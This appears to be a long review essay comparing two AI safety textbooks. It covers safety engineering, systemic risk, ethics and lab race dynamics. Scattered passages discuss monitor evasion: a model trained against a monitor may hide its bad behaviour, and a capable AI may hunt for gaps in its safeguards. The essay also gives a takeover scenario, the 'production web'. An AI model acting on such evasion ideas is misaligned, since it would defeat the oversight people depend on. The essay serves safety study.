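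Hendrycks gives a different caveat, that nines measure how often a system fails but not how much harm its failures do. A game-playing system and a self-driving car can both have three nines but pose very different risks. He also says that if a failure would permanently destroy society, one more nine would make civilisation's expected lifespan ten times longer. This assumes that the failure rate stays constant for a very long time and that nothing else destroys society first. A constant rate is hard to believe because AI systems change so quickly.

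### Eight principles of safe design

Hendrycks lists eight principles that designers should apply from the start, both to AI systems and to the organisations around them.

| Principle | Everyday example | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: keep backups for critical parts | A handbrake backs up the foot brake | Several moral theories vote on a decision |
| Separation of duties: nobody controls the whole system | Different people look after two chemicals that explode when mixed | Several specialised systems replace one general system |
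| Least privilege: give only the access a task needs | Each chemical has its own locked cupboard | An agent has no internet access or administrator rights |
| Fail-safes: make failure harmless | Lift brakes clamp shut when the cable loses tension | The system stops acting when its confidence is too low |
| Antifragility: get stronger under stress | Bones become denser with exercise | The system keeps learning after release |
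| Negative feedback: damp down changes | Sweating cools the body | Monitors disconnect a system that gains too much power |
| Transparency: let operators understand the system | A pilot knows how to override the autopilot | Researchers can inspect how a model makes decisions |
| Defence in depth: use several layers of protection | People wear masks, keep their distance and wash their hands | Developers combine several safeguards |

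He warns that some of these principles can be useless or harmful in a particular system. Antifragility is the clearest example, because a system that can learn from its mistakes can also learn to make new ones. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations there. It soon began to post racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

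Least privilege probably carries over to AI best, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whether the problem is a bug, a hacker or a bad goal. But many of the most useful tasks need a lot of access.

Fail-safes carry over less well. A lift brake works because the fault, a loss of tension, triggers it. A confidence check works only if the AI system's confidence falls when the system is wrong, which may not happen. Adversarial examples, as Hendrycks notes in the next chapter, can leave a neural network confident in a wrong answer, and the check would miss such errors.

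Safeguards can either prevent an accident or limit its harm. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments to keep it afloat but too few lifeboats for its passengers. Hendrycks thinks that prevention usually deserves more effort, but that designers need both kinds of safeguard.

### From broken parts to whole systems

An accident model is a theory of how accidents happen. The Swiss cheese model treats each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks gives an AI example with three slices. Extra training makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" usually stops it from harming people in pursuit of its objective, and AI watchdogs catch 90% of the remaining harmful actions. If each slice lets through 10% of what reaches it, the three together let through one case in 1,000.

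That figure assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases a single cause defeats all three, and their failures are otherwise independent. About 1.1% of cases would then get through, more than ten times as many. A common cause is easy to imagine if developers build the watchdog from the same model it watches. Hendrycks recommends layers that cover different areas and warns that layers can interact. For example, someone who avoids infection by seeing very few people may weaken their immune system. But his rule of thumb that each layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk is optimistic unless developers test the layers together.

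Two related methods help engineers look for gaps. A bow tie diagram puts the accident in the middle, with preventive measures on the left and measures that limit damage on the right. Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works backwards to its possible causes. A fire, for instance, needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so removing any one of them prevents it.

After applying these methods to AI, Hendrycks says that safety engineers largely regard all of them as too simple and outdated. He still considers them useful for finding hazards in some systems, but he objects that they treat an accident as a chain of events leading back to a broken part or a human mistake, when many accidents have no such chain.

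In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as designed, so checking each part separately would not have revealed the problem. The software was supposed to turn off the thrusters when sensors in the legs detected the landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered the movement as a landing, and the software turned off the thrusters too early.

Even when investigators can find the chain of events behind an accident, that chain may not be the most useful thing to change. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, the host could ask the clumsy ones to be careful, but a bigger room would work better. Hendrycks makes the same point about the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. One explanation is that workers let water into the pipes. Another is that managers had neglected the safety systems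 and staff training, which made an accident likely sooner or later.

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent such accidents. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part quickly spreads to others. On this view, extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. For example, two backup monitors might give an operator contradictory instructions.

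The evidence for the opposing theory comes from "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their staff study near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, practise responding to surprises and let experts make decisions regardless of rank.

Hendrycks thinks the debate is unsettled. Some of these organisations have had several near misses, which could mean either that their precautions work or that they have been lucky. He also argues that their success may be hard to copy, because their operators understand the technology almost completely, their processes have barely changed for decades, and safety is part of their purpose. An airline, for example, will lose passengers if its planes keep crashing. None of these conditions fits a company developing frontier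 AI very well, so its managers could adopt the organisations' habits without getting the same results.

The remaining models describe how organisations become less safe over time. Rasmussen's framework assigns responsibility at six levels, from government down to the work itself. Analysts use the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to check whether each level keeps the one below it within safe limits. Dekker's "drift into failure" describes how many small decisions, such as skipping one check, can add up to a serious danger. These models suit AI companies better than the Swiss cheese model does because they include commercial pressure. However, they are better at showing where an organisation is weak than at predicting when it will fail.

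### Tail events and black swans

A tail event is rare but has a very large effect, like the 2008 financial crisis. Such events happen when outcomes have a long-tailed distribution. Height has a thin tail, since nobody is 100 metres tall and one tall person barely changes the average. Wealth has a long tail, and so do earnings from music, where Hendrycks says the top 1% of artists earn about 77% of the revenue. In a long-tailed distribution, a single extreme case can completely change the average, so a long period without a disaster is weak evidence that the average harm is low. The online edition of Hendrycks's textbook has an appendix on these distributions.

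Long tails make it hard to weigh harms against benefits. In an example from Hendrycks, a bet wins $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $10,000 in the remaining one, for an average gain of about $5. If it really loses in three cases out of 1,000, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points, it loses about $15 on average. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

A black swan is a tail event that most people could not have predicted. Hendrycks borrows the example of a turkey that humans feed and protect every day, so all its evidence suggests it is safe until they take it to the slaughterhouse. He also counts COVID-19 as a black swan, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. This loose definition covers both dangers that nobody imagined and dangers that experts described but governments ignored. Brainstorming and red teaming, in which people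 try to break a system on purpose, could help with the first kind, but for the second, governments mainly need to act on the warnings they already have.

Hendrycks describes several mistakes that people make about such events:

- They wait for more information. This is sensible when no single event can do much harm, but with a long tail, most new observations will be ordinary ones and the disaster may come first.
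- They treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. Rare failures may take longer to appear than a new technology has existed.
- They conclude that a precaution was unnecessary because nothing bad happened, when the precaution may be the reason.

These are good arguments against relying on a clean record, but they don't show how much caution is enough. Taken alone, they could justify almost any precaution, since no period without accidents would count against it. Hendrycks does warn that hasty solutions, such as spraying sulphur particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, can create new dangers. But he argues that precise estimates of tail risks overstate what scientists can know. If so, nobody could show that AI had met his target of a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century.

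### Complex systems and their lessons for AI

People can understand a bicycle by studying each part and how it moves the next. They can understand a gas by averaging over its particles. Neither method works for an ant colony, because the ants affect each other too much for averages and too irregularly for a simple mechanism. Hendrycks defines a complex system as one with many connected parts that together have emergent features, meaning features that nobody can in practice work out by studying the parts alone. He lists seven signs of complexity:

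- Emergence. A hundred army ants will walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands form a working colony.
- Feedback and nonlinearity. Effects can loop back on their causes, so a small change may have a large result or none.
- Self-organisation. Order appears without a central plan. Nobody decides in advance which part of a neural network will do what.
- Criticality. Near a tipping point, a small event can have an effect of almost any size, as when one more grain makes a sandpile collapse.
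- Distributed functionality. Many parts share each task, so researchers often can't find a single neuron that represents a concept.
- Scalable structure. Properties change with size in regular but unequal ways. An animal's energy use rises with its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal five times heavier uses only about 3.3 times as much energy.
- Adaptive behaviour. Bees cool an overheated hive by fanning their wings and fetching water.

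He illustrates feedback with an equation for the size of an animal population:

x(n+1) = r · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

Here *x* is the population as a fraction of the maximum its environment can support, *n* counts the generations and *r* is the growth rate. The population grows when it is small, and crowding reduces it when it is large. When *r* is above about 3.57, the model becomes chaotic, and a tiny difference in the starting population leads to very different populations later. Nobody can measure a real starting population perfectly, so long-term prediction fails even though the equation is simple.

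Hendrycks admits that complexity has no standard scientific definition and depends partly on what people understand. Superconductivity, in which some cold materials conduct electricity without resistance, seemed complex until physicists explained it by treating electrons as pairs. Calling AI complex therefore partly reflects current knowledge, and better tools for looking inside models could change that assessment.

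He draws five lessons for AI safety:

1. Theory can't reveal every way a system might fail, so researchers need experiments, just as drug companies need clinical trials.
2. A system may break its goal into subgoals and then pursue one of those instead. A politician who wants more jobs in order to improve people's lives might approve a factory that poisons their water.
3. A safe system may not stay safe when developers make it larger.
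4. Large systems that work have usually grown from smaller ones that worked, so developers should start small and scale up cautiously.
5. A system that depends on people never making mistakes is unreliable, and AI may also act too quickly for people to approve each decision.

The lesson about experiments is hard to reconcile with the warning about tail events, because nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends civilisation. Researchers could experiment on small systems, but the third lesson implies that the results may not hold for large ones. Hendrycks accepts this and says only that cautious scaling is probably the best option.

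How well safety engineering works for AI depends on whether dangerous abilities appear gradually or suddenly. Hendrycks cites language models that suddenly became able to do three-digit arithmetic as they grew. This may be partly due to how researchers score the answers. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets all three right only 12.5% of the time, but at 90% per digit this rises to 73%. Researchers who score only whole answers would see a big jump even though the underlying skill improved more steadily, so finer measurements might provide some warning.

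### When a system reacts to its safeguards

Complex systems often resist attempts to change them. In 1989, Mexico City tried to reduce pollution by banning each car from the roads on certain days, depending on its number plate. Emissions fell at first, but many people bought a second car, often an older and dirtier one, and pollution rose above its original level. Hendrycks compares such a system to a ball in a valley that rolls back whenever someone kicks it uphill. He thinks it is better to move the valley. The Netherlands did something like this when it built cycle paths that made driving less attractive, and about 27% of trips there were by bike, according to a 2018 report he cites. He calls these interpretations largely speculative.

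Antibiotics may be the closest parallel to AI safeguards. They have saved many lives, but bacteria evolve resistance, and faster when the drugs are overused. Something similar could happen if developers repeatedly train a model against the same monitor. The training might remove all the bad behaviour, or only the kinds the monitor can detect.

Most of the engineering examples involve systems that can't work around their safeguards. A lift cable can't learn how the brake works, so a successful test today is good evidence about tomorrow. In the Swiss cheese model, the holes in each layer of defence likewise stay where they are. But a hacker can search for the holes, and a capable AI system with a bad goal might do so too. The engineering analogies therefore hold best for accidental failures, such as software bugs, overloaded equipment and skipped checks. For other failures, AI developers have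 more to learn from computer security, where engineers expect an opponent to study their defences.

### Systemic risk in the Atlas

Grey and Segerie apply similar ideas to society as a whole, and again caution that real risks will mix several causes. Their main example from outside AI is the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. Many banks made choices that seemed reasonable individually but together threatened the whole system, and many AI systems could do the same.

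The 2025 paper version of the chapter describes two ways this could happen. In a decisive failure, a system passes a tipping point and collapses quickly. Trading algorithms caused a small-scale example in the 2010 "flash crash", when they reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. In an accumulative failure, the damage builds up through many small changes. The paper focuses on accumulative failures, which Grey and Segerie think people discuss less often.

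AI can concentrate power because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. More users give them more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. Governments can also use AI to watch their citizens. Grey and Segerie cite research finding that companies produced more software overall after winning government surveillance contracts, so political control and innovation supported each other. They worry that a government with perfect surveillance could have stopped reforms such as the abolition of slavery.

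**Loss of human influence.** CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, the older web version, attributes this mainly to competitive pressure, because companies and countries that don't adopt AI fall behind, and each new use makes it harder to go back. The paper adds that if developers can add AI workers faster than anyone can build factories and infrastructure, labour becomes plentiful and wages fall, and that people who lose economic power also lose political power. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years. That figure comes from economic modelling and depends on assumptions about how quickly AI and physical capital grow.

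**Over-dependence.** People already navigate less well because they rely on GPS. If they also let AI handle their finances, careers and relationships, they may lose the judgement they need to notice bad advice, and would then depend on AI even more. Companies would add to the problem by automating decisions about loans, hiring and medical care that people could once discuss with another person.

AI could erode shared knowledge because it can produce convincing material much faster than people can check it. A newspaper might use AI to save money, and a scientist might use it to publish more. Each decision makes sense on its own, but checking a claim could eventually take more work than most people are willing to do, and many might stop trying to find out what is true.

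Widely used AI systems could lock in today's moral views, making them hard to change. Grey and Segerie ask readers to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the prejudices those systems learned.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the Atlas covers how each process might speed up in much more detail than what might slow it down. Its short note on complex systems describes only feedback loops that amplify change, while Hendrycks also describes loops that dampen it. For example, a flood of fake news might make readers more willing to pay for a newspaper they trust. Nobody knows whether responses like this would be strong enough, but a reader of the Atlas should at least ask. Some of its wording is also too confident, such as the claim that concentrated control of AI infrastructure will be almost impossible to reverse.

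### The production web

Grey and Segerie bring several of these risks together in a story called the production web, which they adapted from work by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. It begins with technology that already exists, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots, and continues in steps:

1. A supply company automates one department at a time, starting with prices and purchasing and moving on to scheduling, deliveries and customer service. Its employees gradually become gig workers who follow instructions on their phones, such as which boxes to move and where.
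2. Automated companies begin to prefer each other. A steel manufacturer asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. The automated ones reply in seconds and the others take hours or days, so within months the manufacturer buys only from automated suppliers.
3. Managers can't keep up. The purchasing system places hundreds of orders while they are still reviewing the first batch, so the company automates management too. The law requires the AI systems to write out their reasoning, but people understand less and less of the data behind it.
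4. Some executives try to bring back human approval. Their competitors close deals in minutes, profits fall behind and shareholders revolt.
5. Governments pass laws that require human oversight. The companies threaten to leave, and other countries offer them tax breaks.
6. Countries negotiate a treaty, but any country that cheats would gain a large advantage, and the agreement fails.
7. Most people don't resist, because houses and food are cheaper and the changes come slowly. By the time they see the pattern, automated systems run the electricity, water and food supply, and turning them off would cause immediate collapse.

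The paper stops there and says the story could end in either sudden disaster or slow decline. CeSIA's older, shorter version has an ending. The automated economy pursues measures that only roughly track human welfare, and it uses up resources that people need and machines don't, including oxygen, until humans can no longer live on Earth. The older version adds that the story doesn't need AI agents with goals of their own, but that such agents would make it more likely.

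Leaving out the ending makes the paper's story more believable, but the paper then explains only how people might lose control of the economy, not why the economy would then kill them or make their lives worse.

Some steps are also weaker than others. Speed matters a great deal in share trading, but a steel manufacturer whose ore spends weeks on a ship gains little from getting a quote a few hours sooner. The political steps aren't quite consistent either. In step 5, governments can't regulate the companies because the companies would leave, yet in step 7, people stay content partly because several governments tax heavily and redistribute the money. A government that can collect those taxes presumably has some power to demand human oversight too. Treaties can also work, and both books mention the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone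 layer.

The last step is the most convincing. CeSIA compares the automated economy to the internet, which nobody could simply switch off today because supply chains depend on it. Such dependence could develop even if governments kept most of their power, because they would need the automated systems too.

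## Ethics: law, fairness, wellbeing and moral uncertainty

Even if developers could build an AI system that reliably pursued any goal they gave it, they would still have to choose the goal. Chapter 6 of the CAIS textbook discusses that choice. At 79 pages, it is longer than the chapter on making a single AI system safe.

Hendrycks starts by listing proposals that sound reasonable: AI systems should do what people tell them, do what is fair, do what makes people happy, and so on. Many people would agree with most of the list, but the items conflict. An obedient system would order cigarettes for a smoker, while one that promoted the smoker's health might refuse. He then examines the main candidates and finds problems with all of them.

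### Law and fairness

One proposal is that AI systems should simply follow the law. In a democracy, citizens have some say over the law, but they don't vote on ethical theories. The law has also developed over many generations and covers most of the matters that people seriously disagree about.

Hendrycks thinks legal language suits AI because it combines rules with standards. A rule might fine anyone driving over 70 mph. It is hard to misread, but it punishes a driver who speeds up briefly to avoid hitting a pedestrian and lets off one who takes a blind bend at exactly 70. A standard, such as a ban on unreasonable driving, can get both cases right but leaves more to the judge. Rules help with a system that might misunderstand its instructions, and standards help with one that looks for loopholes.

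He objects that obeying the law isn't enough. American law mostly doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, even when the rescuer would lose nothing by it. This may do little harm among humans, since many would help anyway, but an AI system that only followed the law would have no reason to. Democracies have also passed immoral laws, including ones that allowed slavery. And many laws depend on what someone knew or intended, which may not make sense for an AI system. He concludes that the law should be a minimum requirement.

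Fairness is harder to specify, because researchers define it in conflicting ways. Hendrycks gives the example of COMPAS, software that more than 100 American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants, and wrongly predicted good behaviour more often for white ones. Its makers replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning the predicted risks matched how often people reoffended.

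Both sides could be right. For example, suppose two groups have 100 people each. In both groups, 80% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

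The labels are calibrated, since they mean the same thing in both groups. But they fail a test called equalized odds, which requires equal error rates, and another called statistical parity, which requires the same share of high-risk labels in each group. Hendrycks cites a theorem that no classifier can pass all three tests unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. (The second exception is a mistake. A perfect predictor would label 50 people in group A and 32 in group B, so it would still fail statistical parity.)

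Deleting race or gender from the data often doesn't reduce bias. One model for screening job applicants learned to associate certain colleges with women and gave graduates of those colleges lower scores. Hendrycks recommends independent audits and including affected people in the design process. These can reveal bias, but a developer still has to choose which kind of fairness matters most.

### Letting the market decide

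Businesses pay for most AI development, so economic incentives will shape AI systems unless somebody intervenes. Hendrycks thinks there is a real case for allowing this. Under ideal conditions, free trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. People in richer countries also tend to live longer, and a growing economy can pay for both a hospital and a school instead of choosing between them.

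But the ideal conditions include perfect information, no monopolies and no side effects on other people. AI companies may also face moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when others will suffer the consequences. Hendrycks imagines a company whose new system would make every employee a thousand times richer but has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident with large-scale loss of life. The company might take that risk because the worst it faces is bankruptcy, but most people outside it would not.

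Even an efficient market can maximise the wrong thing. Suppose a customer would pay up to $20 for a book, the seller would accept $10, and the price is $15. Each gains $5, for a total of $10. If an AI system could predict exactly what each customer would pay, the seller could charge this customer $20. The seller would then get the whole $10, and an economist who looked only at the total gain would see no change.

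Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output, has similar gaps. It leaves out parents' care for their children and most of the value of free resources such as Wikipedia. An AI system told to raise GDP might push people to work longer hours and leave them less happy, which would be another case of proxy gaming, on a national scale. Hendrycks leaves the distribution of AI's gains mostly to his final chapter.

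### Wellbeing, preferences and happiness

If money is only a proxy for wellbeing, an AI system might aim at wellbeing directly. Hendrycks describes three accounts of wellbeing, and a chatbot would behave differently under each. If wellbeing is pleasure, the chatbot should entertain its users. If it consists of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, the chatbot should encourage users to learn something or finish a project. If it means getting what one prefers, the chatbot might give users whatever keeps them coming back, which could include tricks that make it addictive.

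Critics of the pleasure account think it leaves out things that matter, such as knowledge. The objective account can seem elitist because it may imply that someone with no interest in art has a worse life. People have several kinds of preferences, which is a problem for the preference account.

**Revealed preferences** are the preferences people show through their choices. Some AI systems learn them through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Relying on revealed preferences avoids telling people what is good for them, but choices can be misleading. A smoker who wants to quit may still buy cigarettes, and a chess player who wants to win may still make a losing move.

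**Stated preferences** are what people say they want. Developers use them in RLHF, where people rank a model's answers. Hendrycks objects that these rankings mostly reward competence. For example, feedback on code may improve the code a model writes without teaching it to protect anyone's privacy.

Stated preferences are also hard to count. If parents want their children's wishes to come true, counting the parents' preference too gives extra weight to the wishes of children with loving families. Some choices, such as having a child, change what a person wants, and it isn't clear whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

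**Idealised preferences** are what people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. Using them removes the effects of mistakes and manipulation, but nobody has a reliable way to work out what these preferences would be. They might also seem strange to the person. In one of the book's examples, a country music fan has an idealised preference for opera but is miserable when listening to it, so more opera seems unlikely to improve this person's life.

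That example suggests that happiness is what matters. Researchers have trained a model to score written scenarios by how good or bad they would be for people. If a train is heading for three people, the model gives −7.9 to doing nothing and −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits one person instead. Hendrycks suggests using such a model as an "artificial conscience". The main system estimates how useful each action is for its task, and the conscience applies a penalty if the action's wellbeing score falls below a threshold.

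Hendrycks thinks scores like these could have prevented a mistake by Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which told a 10-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. He gives that action a score of −6. Taken at face value, this makes it worse than pulling the lever, which kills someone. A threshold of −5 would penalise the coin challenge but not the lever. The lever may be the right choice, since it saves three people, but the scores don't distinguish a risk of injury from a certain death very well. He does say that such models work only in limited domains.

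He also has a more basic objection to happiness as a goal. A powerful AI system told to maximise happiness might stimulate people's brains directly, which researchers call wireheading. Most people don't want that. One way to rule it out is to add autonomy to a list of objective goods. But if nothing on the list counts unless people freely choose it and enjoy it, the list may not contain much besides autonomy and happiness.

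### Adding up wellbeing

Most important decisions affect many people, so an AI system would also need a way to combine their wellbeing. A social welfare function turns everyone's level of wellbeing into one number for the whole society. The utilitarian version adds the levels up. Prioritarian versions give extra weight to people who are worse off. The most extreme of these is maximin, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person.

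Suppose a government has to choose between two policies that affect three people:

| Rule | Policy A: (10, 10, 10) | Policy B: (1, 20, 20) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 41 | B |
| Sum of natural logarithms | About 6.9 | About 6.0 | A |
| Lowest level | 10 | 1 | A |

With logarithms, each doubling of someone's wellbeing counts the same, however well off they already are. Moving from A to B doubles two people's wellbeing, which adds about 1.4, but the third person falls from 10 to 1, which subtracts about 2.3.

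Hendrycks gives a general formula that covers all three rules:

W = (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

Here *w* is each person's wellbeing and γ is the priority given to the worse off. When γ is 0, the formula is a plain sum. As γ approaches 1, it ranks outcomes as the logarithmic rule does, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. The ranking of the two policies above changes when γ is about 0.64. People who disagree about the policies can therefore compare their values of γ to see how much they disagree, although the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

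Each rule has its difficulties. A utilitarian has no objection to inequality as such, though utilitarians often support redistribution because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Maximin has what Hendrycks calls the "grouch" problem, in which someone who always reports low wellbeing ends up deciding every policy. It would also choose (10, 10, 10) over (9, 1,000, 1,000). (His own maximin example, about a clinic, an education programme and a park, has an error. The education programme wins on one page and the clinic wins six pages later, because the figures have changed.)

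He also presents a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi as a strong argument for the plain sum. He summarizes it as showing that the sum is the only rule that ranks two options equally when each person is equally happy with either, and ranks one option higher if it helps someone and harms nobody. But the logarithmic rule also meets both conditions when the outcomes are certain.

The difference appears when there is risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets 16 and which gets 1. Each gets 8.5 on average, so both prefer the toss to a certain 8. In base 2, the logarithmic rule gives the toss a score of 4 whichever way it lands, and gives (8, 8) a score of 6. It therefore ranks the toss lower, even though both people prefer it. Some would call this a serious flaw, and others reasonable protection for whoever loses.

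The logarithmic rule also depends on where the wellbeing scale starts. If researchers added 10 to every score in the table, policy A would become (20, 20, 20) and B would become (11, 30, 30). The logarithms would add up to about 9.0 for A and 9.2 for B, so B would rank higher. Negative scores, such as the −4.6 for pulling the lever, have no ordinary logarithm.

This is a problem for the book's tentative conclusion. Hendrycks writes that if he had to guess, AI systems might maximise a prioritarian function less extreme than maximin, with wellbeing understood as happiness or objective goods. He suggests that other AI systems could estimate people's wellbeing. But to use the logarithmic version, developers would first have to decide what level of wellbeing counts as zero, which is also an ethical question.

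### Acting when moral theories disagree

Someone who isn't sure which rule is right still has to choose between policies A and B. Hendrycks presents three methods for such cases. Suppose a planner thinks the plain sum has a 45% chance of being the right rule, the logarithmic rule 35% and maximin 20%.

The first method, My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. The planner would follow the plain sum and choose B, despite believing that A is probably better. Hendrycks objects that this method ignores the other theories and how strongly they count against an action.

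The second is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. Here the planner scores each action under each theory, multiplies the scores by the chance that the theory is right and adds up the results. In the book's example, Alex is deciding whether to lie to a murderer to save a friend's life:

- Utilitarianism has a 60% chance and gives lying +500.
- Deontology, which says that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, has a 30% chance and gives it −1,000.
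- Contractarianism, which bases morality on rules people would agree to, has a 10% chance and gives it +100.

The total is 300 − 300 + 10 = 10, so Alex should lie, but only just.

The choice between policies A and B depends on how the planner compares the theories. B is better by 11 under the sum, while A is better by about 0.9 under the logarithmic rule and by 9 under maximin. Weighting each margin by the probability that its theory is true gives about 5.0 for B and 2.1 for A, so B wins. But Hendrycks warns that scores from different social welfare functions aren't comparable. If the planner instead assumes that the choice matters equally under each theory, A wins by 55 to 45. Absolute rules are also a problem, because a theory that treats lying as infinitely bad will outweigh all the others even if it is very unlikely to be true.

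The third method is the moral parliament. Imagined delegates represent each theory in proportion to its chance of being right, and they negotiate and vote. The planner's parliament would have 55 delegates for A and 45 for B, so A would win under majority rule. Hendrycks prefers proportional chances voting, a lottery in which A would have a 55% chance of winning and B 45%. The lottery gives every delegate a reason to look for a compromise.

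Suppose someone proposes a third policy, C, with wellbeing levels of (8, 15, 15). The logarithms of these levels add up to about 7.5, so the logarithmic delegates like C best. The utilitarian delegates prefer C to the lottery because its total is 38, compared with an expected total of about 35 from the lottery. The maximin delegates also prefer C to the lottery because its lowest level is 8, compared with an expected lowest level of about 6. All 100 delegates should therefore vote for C.

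Not every decision has such a compromise, and the planner has to imagine the debate, which makes it easy to reach a convenient answer. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could play the delegates and keep transcripts for people to read. The delegates could also represent the people affected instead of moral theories. He argues that a parliament would be safer than a system devoted to one theory, because a system that compares millions of options will tend to pick those whose value it has overestimated, and other delegates might catch the mistake. But, like AI watchdogs, delegates built from the same model might miss the same errors.

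The chapter has only about a paragraph on each of the main moral theories. The online appendix *Normative Ethics* adds a short overview of the leading theories and their relevance to AI safety. Readers who have never studied philosophy would probably benefit from reading it before the section on moral uncertainty.

### What the Atlas covers

None of the Atlas's nine chapters is about ethics. Ethical topics appear mainly in the systemic risk section of the risks chapter. Grey and colleagues describe the specification chapter as covering how developers can tell an AI system what they want, which is mostly a separate question from what they ought to want.

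CeSIA covers bias in one short paragraph. It says that language models often reflect the opinions and biases in their training data, and it cites research on GPT-3's bias against Muslims. It doesn't compare definitions of fairness, so the CAIS textbook is more useful to a reader who needs to choose one.

The Atlas has more on privacy, which Hendrycks deliberately leaves to other authors. Companies and governments can combine records of someone's purchases, social media and internet use into a detailed picture of their life. Speech recognition could make widespread wiretapping practical, and face recognition could let a stranger identify someone in the street. CeSIA is mainly concerned that this information makes people easier to predict and persuade, which gives more power to whoever holds it.

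CeSIA also discusses value lock-in and recommends that AI systems keep updating their understanding of society's values. But public opinion can get worse as well as better, and a system that only followed it would copy both kinds of change. The passage doesn't explain how to tell improvement from decline. Hendrycks's moral parliament is at least an attempt at an answer, since its delegates could object to a popular view.

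### Does a safety textbook need moral philosophy?

Hendrycks gives two main reasons for teaching ethics. The first is that developers without some background in it may settle moral questions too confidently, or waste time reinventing theories that philosophers have already worked out. The second is that as AI systems get better at pursuing their goals, they may do more damage to any values that developers forgot to include.

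Hendrycks gives another reason in the slides for his earlier course, *Introduction to ML Safety*. He argues that ordinary moral opinion isn't a safe target for AI, because even a few decades ago it included terrible mistakes about race and gender.

There is also a reasonable case for leaving moral philosophy out. Segerie defines alignment only by whether a system follows the intentions of its designers or operators, and a book can teach that without choosing a moral theory. An engineered pandemic is wrong under almost every moral theory, so people can work on preventing one without agreeing about wellbeing. Ethics can also take up a lot of space. The CAIS textbook has far more pages on ethics than on evaluations, and Hendrycks calls his own conclusion speculative.

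The endorsements printed at the front of Hendrycks's book don't help much with this question. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, praises the book's coverage of technical and social questions and recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments, but he doesn't discuss the ethics chapter.

The case for including ethics seems stronger overall, because developers already have to make some of these choices, whether or not they have studied the options. A company that builds a hiring model decides which errors matter most, and one that trains a chatbot decides whose ratings to use. The case is weaker for the chapter's more speculative material, such as its discussion of digital minds that could feel far more pleasure than humans. Some of that space would have been better used for evaluations.

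## Competition between developers, and governance

Developers who agreed completely about what AI should do might still build it unsafely because they compete. Chapter 7 of the CAIS textbook covers such problems, and one of its first examples is a forest. The trees in California's Rockefeller forest are more than 350 feet tall on average. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight using far fewer resources, but if only one tree stopped growing at that height, the others would shade it. Hendrycks thinks AI companies and countries are in a similar position.

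### Why two labs that prefer safety may both race

The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI labs each choose between testing carefully and racing to release. Higher numbers are better, and lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If lab B races, lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better for lab A whatever lab B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice.

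Hendrycks teaches the prisoner's dilemma with two burglary suspects. If both stay silent, each spends one year in jail, and if both confess, each spends three. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five years if the other confesses. Both suspects reason correctly, yet each serves three years instead of one, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

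The labs' result depends on the 4 in the table, which is the value of racing alone. Racing alone is a lab's best outcome only if it values the lead more than it fears an accident. Suppose its managers dislike the danger so much that racing alone is worth just 2.5. The lab then does best by matching its rival, so there are two stable outcomes, a good one in which both labs are careful and a bad one in which both race. This game is called a stag hunt. Labs in a stag hunt may only need convincing evidence that their rivals are being careful, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that evidence wouldn't help because each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does.

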